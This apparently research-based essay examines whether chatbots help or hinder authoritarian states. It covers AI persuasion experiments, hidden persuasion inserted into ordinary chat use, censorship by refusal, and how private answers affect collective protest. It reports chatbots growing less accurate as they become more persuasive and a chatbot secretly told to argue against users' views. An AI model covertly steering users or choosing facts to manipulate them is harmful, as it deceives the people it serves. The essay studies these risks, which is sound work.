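No method of personalisation added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and untailored messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested an assistant that argued against expert advice on everyday decisions, and the neutral version without personal context persuaded best. These results are good evidence that crude targeting adds little persuasion, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone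 has confided in for years, since the models in the large study knew only a few facts about each person.

The number of facts mattered much more. In the large study, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions of the test, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

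The chatbots were less accurate when they were more persuasive. In fact-checking, 81% of all the claims were rated accurate, but the share was 62% when the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more of them.

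When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better, which suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded them. A state could therefore influence people with accurate facts alone, by choosing which ones the chatbot mentions. The state would not need the best model either. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

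### Champions, canvassers and petitions

A later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage apparently came from the amount of information the models could supply, which a state's human propagandists cannot match in text. The advantage might be smaller in spoken conversation.

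A change of opinion does not necessarily lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and telling it to use facts was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

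A government could use such a chatbot to get its supporters to a rally. Its opponents could use one to rally their own supporters, unless the chatbot refused to help them organise, as Chinese models often do. But signing a petition in Britain is easy and safe, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot could persuade anyone to risk prison.

### Slanted models and warnings

Waight and colleagues argue that the persuasive power of chatbots gives states a stronger reason to control their media, because state-written text makes models more favourable to the state. But a model that merely leans one way may persuade people much less than one told to argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two with 1,523 Americans, who had three-minute chats about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Some models were told to argue for one side. Others,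 chosen because they already leaned that way, were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The effect of deliberate persuasion was 3.4 times as large as that of the natural lean, measured on the odds scale. The researchers stopped recruiting early because they had little chance of detecting any effect of the natural lean.

This is a problem for a state that relies only on slanted training data, at least over a few minutes and on subjects that Americans debate constantly. It is weaker evidence about a reader who hears only one account of an unfamiliar event. A state that can dictate post-training or the system prompt can also make the model argue for the state's position.

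A chatbot may persuade foreigners even when they think it comes from a rival state. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, which they introduced either as "DiscoveryAI", an American product, or as "ZhengheAI", a Chinese one. People had less personal trust in the supposedly Chinese chatbot at the start, but it changed their opinions just as much. The debates were about government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so the result may not hold for a conversation about Taiwan.

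A more specific warning seems to work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read that its training data favoured the other party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning before the conversation helped. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who recognised a chatbot's bias still moved towards its position. People may need to hear about the bias before the conversation begins, and a government that controls the press can prevent such warnings.

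### From paid volunteers to daily use

Most of these studies paid people to discuss politics. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In daily life, people can change the subject or close the chat.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change users' political views. They built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and make pictures, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive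 conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing.

One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the team had added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. The estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068, so rarity does not fully explain the result. A passing remark persuades much less than a conversation full of facts. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

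Velez and colleagues tested the case of a company that secretly inserts a message into conversations. A state with power over every chatbot has an easier task in some respects. It can wait until someone asks about Taiwan and control that answer, without having to steer a chat about recipes towards the subject. If every company follows the same rules, users who dislike the bias cannot escape it by switching companies. But the state still needs people to ask about such subjects. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues quote. The share may be different in a country where people have nobody else they can safely ask.

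The persuasion scores from paid volunteers are therefore best read as measuring how much a chatbot can persuade someone who is willing to argue with it. They do not predict how far a whole population's opinions will move.

### Censorship with one witness

The person who wrote a deleted post knows it has gone, and so may everyone who had read it. When a chatbot refuses a question, there is no missing text to notice, because the answer never existed. The user may blame her wording, try again and get a reply. If her neighbour gets an answer at the first attempt, the two may conclude that the software is unreliable.

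Public backlash depends on people knowing that they have lost the same thing. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, its users lost the service on the same day and could all see why their friends had stopped posting. Chatbot users see only their own refusals and do not know how many others have received them. Many users get the official account instead of a refusal. In tests by Yang and colleagues, such answers outnumbered open refusals by more than two to one. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) adds that readers who do not know China's official vocabulary may find it hard to recognise in an answer.

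Outside auditors have a similar problem. King and colleagues could read Chinese posts before the censors removed them, so they knew what people had wanted to say. An auditor of a chatbot has to make up the questions and can count only the refusals they produce. Outsiders rarely see the company's logs, which would show what users ask and how often they get no answer. If the chatbot stores information from past conversations, it may also reply differently to an auditor's new account than to one with a long history.

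As Velez and colleagues point out, hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors, or anyone else, can notice a change by regularly repeating the same questions. This should catch a slant that affects everybody, but one that affects only certain users would be much harder to find unless those users shared their conversations. Researchers have collections of chats that people agreed to share, but a citizen of an authoritarian state would take a risk by contributing a political conversation.

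### What five citizens know about each other

Other people don't see what a chatbot tells a user, just as they don't see what it refuses to say. Any forbidden truth it tells therefore reaches one person at a time, which limits what people can do with it.

In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran explained why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe had surprised almost everyone. People under a harsh government hide their real opinions, which Kuran called preference falsification, so each critic may think that few others agree. Kuran imagined ten people who would each oppose the government openly once a certain share of the group was doing so. One would speak out alone, two need 20%, and the others need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. Only the first speaks out, because everyone else needs more than 10%. If one of the two who need 20% comes to need only 10%, that person joins in, which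 raises the share enough for the next person to join, and the protest grows to nine people. A small private change can therefore have a large public effect, but only if people can see how many have already joined.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied how people learn that others share their discontent. Every Monday in the autumn of 1989, people marched in Leipzig, in East Germany, and everyone else could judge from the size of the crowd how widespread the discontent was. By 9 October about 70,000 were marching. If a million people complained to chatbots on the same evening, there would be no crowd to show others how many were discontented.

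In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe examined a further requirement, common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe used this to explain public ceremonies, and why companies advertise on the most popular television programmes when people want their products only if others have them. Viewers learn about the product and also that millions of others have just heard about it.

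This matters for protest. Suppose the mayor of Anna's town stole the money for the pumps. Anna, Boris, Clara, David and Elena would each protest if they knew about the theft and were sure that three of the others would come. Each of them asks a chatbot, alone at home, and learns the truth. But Anna doesn't know whether the others have asked, so she can't be sure that three will come, and she stays at home. The others reason in the same way, and nobody protests.

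Suppose that each of them also learns privately that the other four know. Anna can now be sure that Boris has heard about the theft, but he too will come only if he is sure that three others will. She does not know that he received the second message, so she cannot rule out that he still thinks he may be the only one who knows. She has the same doubt about Clara, David and Elena, so again nobody protests. A third private message would leave a similar doubt about who had received it.

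A broadcast removes all these doubts. If a loudspeaker van announces the theft while the five are in the square, each hears it, sees the others hear it and knows that they have seen this too. If the announcement also gives a time and place, each can expect the others to come. This common knowledge makes the protest possible but does not guarantee it, because they may still stay at home if each expects the rest to be afraid.

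Real people rarely insist on being sure. Suppose that any of the five who has heard about the theft will go if there is at least a 90% chance that three others will come. If they all assume that each person has a 50% chance of having heard, Anna puts the chance that at least three of the other four know at 5 in 16, or 31%, and stays at home. If they all assume a 90% chance, her estimate rises to 95%, and she goes. A chatbot could therefore work rather like a broadcast if everyone in town used it and assumed that it told everyone the same thing, though that assumption is less safe when replies are tailored to each user.

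A user can make a chatbot's private answer public by posting a screenshot, but censors can then treat it like any other post, and neighbours may wonder whether it was faked. The user can also tell a neighbour in person. If *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is correct, long use of chatbots might make people less inclined to do this, which could weaken the private talk between friends through which grievances usually spread.

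A state that persuades people in private also loses the chance to show them how many others comply. Spectators at a parade can see that thousands of people have turned out for the government, willingly or not, whereas a citizen persuaded by a chatbot does not know whether the neighbours have been persuaded too. Governments that want to look invincible therefore have good reason to keep their television stations.

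### A patient source or a patient persuader

On an optimistic view, private conversation shifts power from the state to the user. A person who would never raise a forbidden subject in a café can ask a chatbot about it, dispute the answer and ask again, without embarrassment and with no neighbour listening who might report them. Preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views in public, still keeps them from learning what others think, but a chatbot can at least stop them from deceiving themselves.

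On the pessimistic reading, private conversation with a chatbot lets the state keep trying to persuade each user and record who needed persuading. It also makes leaked truths less dangerous to the state, because the people who learn them do not know who else has. A government could therefore tolerate a chatbot that sometimes gives a forbidden answer more easily than a newspaper that printed it once.

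Both readings describe possible uses of the same technology, and which one applies depends mostly on who runs the model. The state can influence which arguments a licensed service presents and what it omits, but it cannot alter an open-weight model that Anna already has on her computer.

The state can learn that Anna asked about the pumps only if chats are logged, and her neighbours don't find out either way. The rulers Kuran describes were as badly informed as their subjects, because people lied to both. A government that could search everyone's chats would know that the whole town was angry while each resident still felt alone, and it could repair the pumps or arrest someone before the residents found out about each other. This assumes that officials look at the records and that people keep asking. People who suspect that someone is reading their chats may go back to hiding what they think,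 and the state would then lose its advantage.

Users can compare the answers of rival chatbots. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* replayed real political questions from ChatGPT users to five other companies' models, and AI judges rated 883 sets of answers. All the models leaned liberal overall, but by different amounts. The liberal share exceeded the conservative share by 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and by 24 for Mistral Large 3's. A user who put the same question to both might notice what one of them left out. Comparing rivals under the same censorship law is much less useful, because they may all omit the same event.

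People also have to be willing to use a foreign rival. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports interviews in which some Chinese users said they felt safer with domestic chatbots because their data would stay in China. One objection to foreign AI was that "you never know where your data goes". Choosing a domestic chatbot is a sensible precaution for someone who worries about a foreign company, but it leaves the record of their questions within reach of the Chinese police.
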